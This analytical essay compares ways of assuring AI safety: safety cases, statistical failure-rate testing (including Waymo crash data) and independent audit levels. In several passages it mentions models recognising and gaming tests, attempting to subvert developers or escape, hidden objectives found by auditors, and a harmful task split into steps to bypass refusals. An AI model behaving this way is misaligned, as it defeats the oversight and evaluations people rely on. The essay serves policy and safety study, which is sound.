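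The fifth type is comparative, and developers may find it the most tempting. The seller argues that the agent makes no more mistakes than the clerk it replaces. Lee and colleagues think such reasoning is often unavoidable when there is no reliable answer key to test against. In their case study, a system helps a government evaluate tenders, a task on which competent people can disagree. But they point out that nobody may have certified the existing system or process. Showing that a new system is no worse than the old one is a weak reason to accept its risk if nobody decided that the old risk was acceptable.

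The evidence in their scheme includes tests, expert opinion, formal proofs, data from real use, and mechanistic evidence about what happens inside a model. They expect these types to overlap, so the classification works best as a checklist. If all the evidence consists of test scores, a reviewer can ask why there is no other kind.

### What safety engineers think is missing

Feakins and colleagues come from the engineering tradition that produced safety cases, and they think most frontier safety cases leave out much of the original method. They mainly object that developers argue from tests on a finished model. An airliner is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design to reduce risk. Successful test flights confirm those decisions but could not replace them. A frontier developer may call a model safe to deploy because it looked for dangerous behaviour in the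 finished model and did not find any.

Supporters of this view want the safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. At the start, managers might consider whether a new architecture would make the model's reasoning harder to follow. During training, the developer might remove material about weapons from the data, and it would record why it thought that was enough. Readers could then see what the developer knew at each stage and what it did about it.

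Lee and colleagues describe nearly the same change and consider it largely unavoidable. They argue that assurance for AI is moving from justifying a design to justifying behaviour, because developers discover a model's capabilities only after training it. Nobody designs a model's ability to write malicious code the way an engineer designs a fuel valve. They have a point, since a record of sensible training decisions is a weaker guide to how a model will act than engineering drawings are to how an aircraft will perform. The record is still worth having, particularly if the tests at the end are doubtful. A developer that knows it rewarded deceptive answers during training has reason for concern, whatever the model's test scores.

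Feakins and colleagues also criticize the logic of a template for arguing that a model is incapable of cyberattacks. It attaches evidence directly to the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument connecting the two. They also dislike a suggestion by Clymer and his co-authors that regulators could gradually harden safety case arguments into fixed standards. They think safety cases exist so that operators can argue from their own circumstances, and that fixed rules would bring back the system Cullen wanted to leave.

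Feakins and colleagues also ask which harms belong in the case. Clymer and his co-authors concentrate on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues describe a developer that gives its model the wrong goal by mistake, and ask whether that is a hazard from the start or only once the expected damage reaches billions. Safety engineers would list it from the start and estimate its severity afterwards. If the case covers only disasters, a developer may have no reason to record the small failures that come before one.

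Deciding how much risk may remain is harder. British regulators use the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues propose this principle for cases where even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite, but it does not seem to help there. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate, and the developer could never justify a decision to stop adding safeguards. Someone would first have to put a limit on the severity or the probability, as Buhl and colleagues do when they propose a maximum yearly chance of a disaster of a given size.

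Feakins and colleagues sketch their own safety case. Its top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each danger, the case includes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The structure is clearer than in much earlier work, but the evidence comes from published research on different systems, so the sketch cannot show whether a real developer could supply all the evidence for one model.

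### Driverless vehicles

Companies that put AI on public roads already have to think about completing such a case. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. To conform, a manufacturer must produce a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and have it independently assessed. The standard does not set a number of test miles or an acceptable level of risk. Much of its text consists of prompts meant to expose things the manufacturer might have forgotten, like the duplicate payment in the invoice example.

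UL 4600 is a standard for making arguments, and it combines the conformity view with the safety case view quite well. A committee can agree on what a good argument must address even when it cannot agree on a passing score. An assessor can then confirm that the manufacturer has dealt with topics such as faulty sensors and emergency vehicles.

The UN regulation on automated driving systems, drafted for adoption in 2026, makes the safety case one of several checks. An approval authority would audit the manufacturer's safety management system, assess the vehicle's safety case, and compare both with tests on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer would also have to monitor its vehicles in use and report what it learned, including crash data. This is close to what Feakins and colleagues want from frontier developers, since approval would depend on how the company works as well as on the finished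 product.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. In draft rules of April 2025, it proposed that manufacturers support their applications with a safety case. In October 2023, the department had suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. One of the grounds was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A safety case would not prevent a company from doing this, but it would give the regulator specific written statements to check the company's conduct against.

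Some companies write safety cases that no regulator has asked to approve. Aurora, a self-driving lorry company, decided for itself when its safety case was complete. It announced the completion in 2025 and began driverless deliveries in Texas. Within weeks PACCAR, which manufactured the lorry and had its own reputation at stake, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but said that the lorry could operate safely without a person there.

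### OpenAI's cases for training runs

No equivalent permit exists for training a frontier model, but OpenAI has begun to write safety cases for some of its own training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The guidelines do not cover later use of the model inside the company or by customers, as *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express points out.

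The documentation should cover the technical safeguards for the run, how the company manages it, and the investigation of any misalignment incidents. Some of the guidelines concern the quality of the evidence. The Indian Express reports that under these guidelines, developers should review training data by hand and with AI agents, track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if that recognition exceeds limits they have set.

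thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists the main headings on management. They include approval by senior leaders, audits, the completeness of the account of residual risk, and a section for dissent. The last involves a pre-mortem, in which people imagine that the run has already gone wrong and explain why. After an incident the developer should look for the root cause, write a post-mortem and publish its findings.

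According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders should review each safety case, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them should be able to veto the training run. The leaders in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and incident response, and the company would consider both in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically.

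The individual veto is an important change on paper because one unconvinced head of safety could halt a run that everyone else supports. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Individual veto holders would still work for the company whose run they were stopping, and thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff so that the power is not limited to one level of management.

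Practice may also be narrower than the rule. The guidelines concern any frontier reinforcement learning run, but Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company prepares safety cases before certain runs that it expects to increase a model's capabilities significantly. OpenAI must therefore predict which runs those are, and it needs to justify that prediction too, because developers often discover capabilities only after training.

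*Managing frontier AI risk*, an OpenAI post of 18 November 2026, extended the account. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model advances from one stage to the next. At each stage OpenAI judges whether its combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements, and the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. OpenAI acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases.

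OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says that new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it difficult to reach the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The admission is to its credit, but it also affects how much weight an outsider should give the word "case". OpenAI judges its own safety cases, under guidelines it wrote, whereas a nuclear regulator can refuse permission to an operator that submits one.

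thezvi thinks that full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the habit of enumerating known problems, since the dangerous one may be missing from the list. He also wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Otherwise a developer could report a year without incidents when its model had been trying to escape every week. The same uncertainty affects OpenAI's wider proposal that developers prove their safeguards at successive capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) observes that the company left open how anyone would enforce those thresholds and what role governments might have.

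### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Feakins and colleagues quote one definition of a safety case that calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, worries about the word "compelling". In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook or explain away contrary evidence. Even honest people can show this confirmation bias. Leveson thinks safety engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe. She also complained that there was very little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents.

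Britain had already seen a safety case fail badly. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that leaking fuel had most probably reached a very hot pipe close to a fuel tank. The hazard had been part of the aircraft's design for decades.

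BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005 to find such hazards. Haddon-Cave's 2009 report called the work "riddled with errors". The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and many of them treated the safety case as a formality that would confirm this. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but presented the task to its customer as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without properly checking the work.

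Feakins and colleagues call this kind of exercise "paper safety" and see the same danger in frontier AI. They point to a related worry from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who has argued that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. AI developers could also repeat the Nimrod team's main assumption. A developer whose last five models caused no disaster may start its safety case for the sixth already assuming that the model is safe.

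Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to read, and have the people who operate the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to change the writers' attitude. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Clymer and his co-authors later used the term for a second document, which argues that the AI system is dangerous and which a regulator would read beside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. They are right about the history, but a regulator could still find it useful to hear from someone whose job is to argue the other side.

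Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a more systematic response, which they call Assurance 2.0. They accept that people who write safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, so they require writers to search actively for reasons to doubt the case, called defeaters, and to record each one with its answer. If the writers cannot resolve a doubt, they must say so and explain why they accept the remaining risk. In the Nimrod case, this would have shown the open hazards to anyone deciding whether the work was complete. It would not have helped with a hazard that nobody thought of, and a writer who wants to finish can always record easy doubts and answer them well.

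That is why supporters of safety cases also want challenge from people who did not write them. OpenAI took a step in this direction on 16 November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors whose first work will complement its safety cases. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
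- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion in internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

These are the right kind of claims because an assessor could find any of them false. Apollo can also publish the questions it was unable to assess. QinetiQ's role shows that appointing an independent adviser achieves little if the adviser does not examine the work, so the arrangement's value will depend on how hard Apollo tries to disprove the claims and how much it can see.

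Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to be explicit about confidence, but they do not think a single number can express it for a whole case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA gave good reason for this caution in 2017, when they examined a dozen proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and found that each could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby instead ask whether the argument is logically sound, what doubts remain, and how well each piece of evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite.

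The last of these can be calculated from *p*, the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *q*, the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure they discuss is (*p* − *q*)/(*p* + *q*), which is close to 1 when the evidence strongly favours the claim and 0 when it makes no difference.

If the agent's true rate of altered payments is 1 in 400,000, the probability of finding none in the 40,000 test invoices is about 0.9. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, just too high for the claim to be true, the probability is about 0.02. The score is then 0.88/0.92, or about 0.96, and the test is excellent evidence. But if the agent can recognise test invoices and behaves well only on those, a clean result is about as likely whether the claim is true or false. In that case *q* is also about 0.9, and the score falls to zero. Testing another 40,000 invoices of the same kind would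 not raise it. The seller would have to show that the agent could not tell test invoices from real ones, or bring evidence from payments that the agent had no reason to think were a test.

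## The view that measured failure rates should decide

Ordinary use is the easiest place to find payments that the agent has no reason to think are tests, and somebody can count how many of them go wrong. People who put measurement first would let that count decide whether the agent is safe enough.

Supporters of this view reason that the public wants fewer accidents, and that standards and safety cases are only ways to achieve that. A firm that loses three payments in a year can count them without having to follow anyone's argument. It can also compare the agent with whatever did the work before, much as American regulators clear many medical devices by comparing them with older ones. If a clerk got 1 invoice in 2,000 wrong and the agent gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, the firm gains from the change even if nobody can explain how the agent works. A developer may also improve its safety case by hiring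 better writers, without reducing the number of payments its agent loses.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that designers of an aircraft or a chemical plant who state every other risk as a number have no good reason to exempt the software. Most of the paper, though, is about how hard it is to justify such a number.

### How many trials a claim needs

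Treat each invoice as a trial that fails with probability *p*. The agent gets through one invoice with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent whose true rate is *p* or worse can still produce a clean run of *n* invoices by luck, but with at most that probability. To claim a rate below *p* with confidence *C*, the tester needs enough trials to push the probability of such luck down to 1 − *C*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives

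*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a rate of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, *n* is ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999), or 29,956 invoices with no altered payments. Dividing 3 by *p* gives nearly the same answer. By the same formula, 500 clean invoices rule out only rates above about 1 in 167.

If one payment goes wrong, the tester must allow for the chance that a bad agent would have had either no failures or exactly one. The condition becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1 − *C*, and the requirement rises to about 47,400 invoices. Two failures raise it to about 63,000 and three to about 77,500. Three altered payments in 40,000 invoices therefore do not support a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000, even though the observed rate is lower than that.

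The tester also has to fix the plan in advance. Suppose the seller plans 29,956 trials, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 47,400 trials, hoping for no more failures. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above the claimed limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true. Good agents would often fail the test too. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the claimed limit, would get through 30,000 invoices without a failure only about 22% of the time. A seller who wants a fair chance of passing needs either a much better agent or a much longer test.

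All of this assumes that the trials are independent. If the 30,000 invoices come from 40 suppliers who send nearly the same document every month, an agent that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest, and the test provides much less evidence than 30,000 independent trials would. The formula also assumes that conditions in the test match those in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. Someone must also notice every failure. An agent that performs a million tasks a day would finish 30,000 in about 43 minutes, but people might need months to check them.

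Finally, the system must stay the same throughout the measurement. A firm with 2,000 invoices a month would need 15 months to reach 30,000, and its supplier may change the model several times before then. Fifty such firms could reach the total together in about nine days if their invoices were alike. Measurement therefore works best for common tasks that many customers do in the same way.

### Why testing cannot show very low rates

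One part in 10,000 is a modest goal compared with the requirement engineers most often quote for civil airliners, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini show that this requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of such a failure over 30 years from just one of the many systems on board.

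They then consider an assessor who has no earlier opinion about a program and has watched it run for *t*₀ hours without failure. For this assessor, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. To give it an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the assessor must already have watched it for a billion, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

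Fixing faults during testing improves reliability slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those left behind rarely cause failures. In the testing of one military-style command and control system, nearly twelve times as much running time increased the average time to failure less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair may also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and the only way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the program for a long time afterwards.

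A good record with earlier products adds less than people tend to think. Under the same assumption of no earlier opinion, a method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n* will succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a developer's last five models caused no disaster, the probability that the sixth will cause none is 6/7, or about 86%. Even this is generous, because it assumes the sixth model resembles the others.

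Industries that needed very low rates therefore worked around the problem. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical failure rate for software, because no available method could justify one, and asks for good development practice instead. British nuclear guidance told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in every 10,000 times it has to act, so a plant that needs a lower rate must have separate protection. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a later general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate the lowest rates.

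The nuclear rule suits the invoice agent quite well. A seller that can show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by testing can rely on the clerk, and on the agent's lack of permission to release a payment, for the remaining protection.

### What driverless cars have shown

Measurement is most likely to work for self-driving cars, because they cover great distances on public roads and governments already record crashes by human drivers, but even here the outlook was poor in 2016. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the formula above to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. It would take 100 cars 12.5 years to cover that distance, running day and night at 25 miles an hour. A developer would need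 about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that its cars were 20% safer than human drivers.

Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, and the same calculation gave 3.9 million failure-free miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release. They recommended pilot schemes, with rules that regulators would revise as results came in.

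Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in the five areas where it operates. The human benchmark comes from police records for passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most and corrects it for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. By this count, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, regardless of who was at fault.

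| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

These differences are large and based on reasonable numbers of crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, or about 3 where the benchmark predicts 58. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so if the benchmark is exact, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

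The method has been through peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which was written for Waymo, used the first 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes there in which an airbag deployed (interval 76% to 98%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent than with human drivers.

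*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found similar results overall. It compared only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

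The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures use different outcomes, periods and benchmarks, so both may be right, but a city official's impression would depend heavily on which one they heard. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Collision Repair Mag reports that this figure comes from only about 555,000 miles, over which a human driver at the average rate for the whole study would have had about two such crashes.

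IIHS also depended on Waymo for the mileage. Companies have to report crashes to the federal government but not the distance they drive, and only Waymo published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. The researchers counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox, but without mileage they could not tell whether either number was high.

Because mileage data were missing, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crashes instead of the rate, and so could include every company. The share of driverless crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to report. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share of driverless crashes. These results agree with the pattern in Waymo's figures, though a mix of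 crashes cannot show how often a fleet crashes.

Jang also found two problems with relying on counts. About half of the driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger, and Jang attributes about 42% of the apparent gap in severity to the fact that an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. The second problem undermines the claim that measurement does not depend on anyone's writing, because the companies write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model's classifications, based on the descriptions, matched this in only 7. This problem affects Waymo's main figures less, because they rely mostly on police reports and on separate entries for injuries and airbags.

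Insurance claims provide another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, claims were 86% and 90% lower. This comparison is harder and arguably fairer, since Waymo's passengers might otherwise be buying new cars.

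Some outcomes are still too rare to measure. Waymo's tables combine deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing a lower rate with 95% confidence. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected from the benchmark, and does not treat the difference as significant. The comparison also provides no evidence about driving in snow.

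No regulator or insurer appears to have changed what it demands because of these results. CBT News reports that recalls and federal scrutiny of particular incidents have continued while regulators consider how to standardise crash reports. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained with some justification in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. But IIHS, whose study he welcomed, says current data collection is too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously, because researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and read the crash reports by hand.

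Waymo approves each software release under its internal safety framework rather than relying on its crash record, and argues in a safety case that the system is "safe enough" before the release has driven any passengers. It later uses crash figures to check whether that process works. Supporters of measurement can fairly reply that this check is what persuades outsiders, but Waymo, which has the best failure data in the field, still needed a safety argument to get permission to collect that data.

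### Claims that a failure rate cannot support

The limits of measured failure rates are clearest for catastrophes. Showing by measurement that a system meets Buhl and colleagues' sample objective, a chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10 million a year, would take about 30 million years of operation without a disaster. The Nimrod's 30 years of successful flying were far too short to reveal the danger from the hot pipe.

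A developer could count near misses, which happen more often than disasters. If an agent tries to get around its permissions ten times a year and the safeguards stop it each time, that count is useful, and it ought to fall. But to turn it into a probability of disaster, the developer must also estimate how many attempts would get past the safeguards and how bad the worst would be. If no attempt has yet succeeded, the count can't provide those estimates, and the developer has to argue for them.

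Deliberate misuse is a different problem because attackers choose their trials. If a safeguard fails on 1 in 10,000 varied attempts to trick it, then by the formula above, someone who makes 30,000 such attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. They can then repeat the trick and share it with others, which raises the failure rate from almost nothing to whatever the attackers want. A low failure rate against last year's fraudsters is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard will stop this year's. Testers can still usefully measure how much effort skilled attackers need, but that also falls as attackers learn.

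Frequent model replacement weakens even ordinary claims. If every new model counts as a new system, the tester has to start again from zero. If it counts as the same system with repairs, Littlewood and Strigini's warning about repairs applies, and a few weeks may be too short to discover a new fault. Waymo's 271 million miles also cover successive software releases, so they are good evidence about the company's record of improving its cars but weaker evidence about its latest release. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a failure rate measured before release may not hold in use.

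### Combining a count with an argument

An assessor rarely starts with no opinion, and a good safety case should influence the assessment. Littlewood and Strigini discuss using Bayes' theorem, which combines a prior belief with evidence to give an updated belief. But an assessor who has to state a prior probability for every possible failure rate will end up inventing most of them, and the invented ones can determine the result.

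Littlewood and others at City University in London later developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only a belief that the argument can support, and the method fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the system.

Suppose that after reading the seller's case, an assessor is 80% sure that the invoice agent wrongly alters no more than 1 payment in 100,000. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 if the assessor is right, and only just above 1 in 10,000 if the assessor is wrong. The first kind of agent would get through 20,000 invoices without a failure with probability 0.82, and the second with probability 0.135. After a clean test, the probability that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 is therefore at least

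(0.8 × 0.82) / (0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.135) ≈ 0.96.

About 17,300 clean invoices would be enough for 95%, compared with nearly 30,000 for a test with no argument behind it. The comparison is loose, because the probability that a claim is true is not the same as a confidence level, but the argument does reduce the amount of testing needed. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the quality of the argument. An assessor who is only 50% sure at the start needs about 32,700 invoices, so a weak safety case does not reduce testing.

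The method helps much less with catastrophes. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that a model meets the objective of less than a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe a year, and ten years then pass without one. A model just over the limit would also have had a 0.999999 probability of getting through those years without a catastrophe, so the record is almost no evidence that the model meets the objective. The assessor still cannot guarantee more than the 80% confidence that came from the argument.

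## The view that independent evaluators should decide

If most of an assessor's confidence has to come from an argument, it matters who the assessor is. The developer ran most of the tests, chose which ones to report, and will make money if readers accept its conclusion. People who favour independent evaluation would leave the judgement to an outsider who has seen the same evidence and gains nothing from reading it favourably.

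Supporters of this view don't have to assume that developers lie, because the confirmation bias that Leveson feared in safety cases can lead honest staff to explain away a bad test result, especially when a launch is near. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their questions or sign off early. They also point to the Boeing 737 MAX, where the authorities left too much of the certification to the manufacturer and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

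Much of the evidence about an AI system's safety has to stay secret. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may itself contain information that would help someone make them. A full description of a company's security would help thieves, and privacy law protects some of the training data. An expert can read such material in confidence and tell everyone else the conclusion, as financial auditors do. One team can also examine a model on behalf of thousands of customers who could not do it themselves.

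There is some evidence that independent evaluators find safety problems. Government testers in the United Kingdom and the United States discovered some in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. An evaluator that works with several developers can also compare them. The other views also require independent evaluators, because somebody has to confirm that a company followed the standard, look for flaws in its safety case or check how it counted its failures.

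### What a frontier AI audit covers

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed proposal in January 2026. In their definition of a frontier AI audit, outsiders verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep and secure access to information that is not public. By this definition, a researcher who tests the public version of a chatbot is not auditing it, though the work may be useful.

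Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate models and would gain from more demand for audits. But the paper proposes rules that would restrict those organisations, such as limits on staff moving between auditors and developers. It also recommends that governments set minimum requirements and supervise auditors, while private organisations do most of the auditing.

The authors think auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can still mislead, which they call an abstraction error. An auditor might approve a company's best-known product while its engineers use a more powerful version internally with fewer restrictions. Two safe components can also make an unsafe product. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry out the same task when software feeds it one step at a time. A company may also protect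 its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

To avoid such errors, the auditor would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how people make decisions. The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and harms that arise from how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence.

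The proposal does not cover companies that build on another company's model, such as the seller of the invoice agent. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of such a seller would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends three weeks with a model should express less confidence than one who spends three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs and dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and they call the costs very uncertain.

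| Level | Time and access | What a reader may believe | What could still be wrong | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews. | The auditor found no glaring problem in this system. | The model has abilities that only skilled prompting brings out. Staff do not do what the documents describe. The company is hiding something. | $300,000–600,000; possible now |
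| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Some access to the model's internals; samples of logs and training data; safety cases; interviews across departments. | The company was not careless or selective in the areas the auditor checked. | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud. | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages; continuous monitoring. | The conclusion is very likely true of the whole company. | Somebody has compromised the monitoring equipment, or several parties are colluding. | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
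| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several audit teams; surprise inspections; tamper-evident records from the hardware. | The conclusion holds even if the company is determined to cheat. | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of. | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

An audit's AAL describes how sure the auditor is, not how safe the system is, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

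An AAL-1 auditor might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This would not show that the model cannot do so. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and reads the records of its release decisions, so it has a good chance of noticing if the company reported only its flattering results. The auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it.

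The two highest levels are meant to remove that assumption. At AAL-3, the auditor tallies the company's chip use, because a large secret training run would leave a gap in the tally. AAL-4 borrows from how arms control treaties are verified, and the authors think governments may eventually need it to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

As of January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. Most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible.

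An AAL-1 auditor takes much of what the company says at face value, which is a problem for people who want evaluators to decide. The auditor's opinion is worth more than the company's own, but it may repeat the company's mistakes. Some other professions would not call such an engagement an audit.

More access seems to help. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send it queries, did not. Four teams are a small sample, and researchers had planted the flaw, but the result supports the order of the access levels.

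A developer might refuse access to whatever looks worst. To address this, Brundage and colleagues adopt a rule from financial auditing. If a company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, which in effect puts the burden of proof on the company.

### Whether the audited model is the one in use

An audit of one version of a model is of little use to customers running another. Lee and colleagues warned that suppliers can update a model without notice, and Brundage and colleagues observe that companies frequently do so without letting outsiders reassess the risk.

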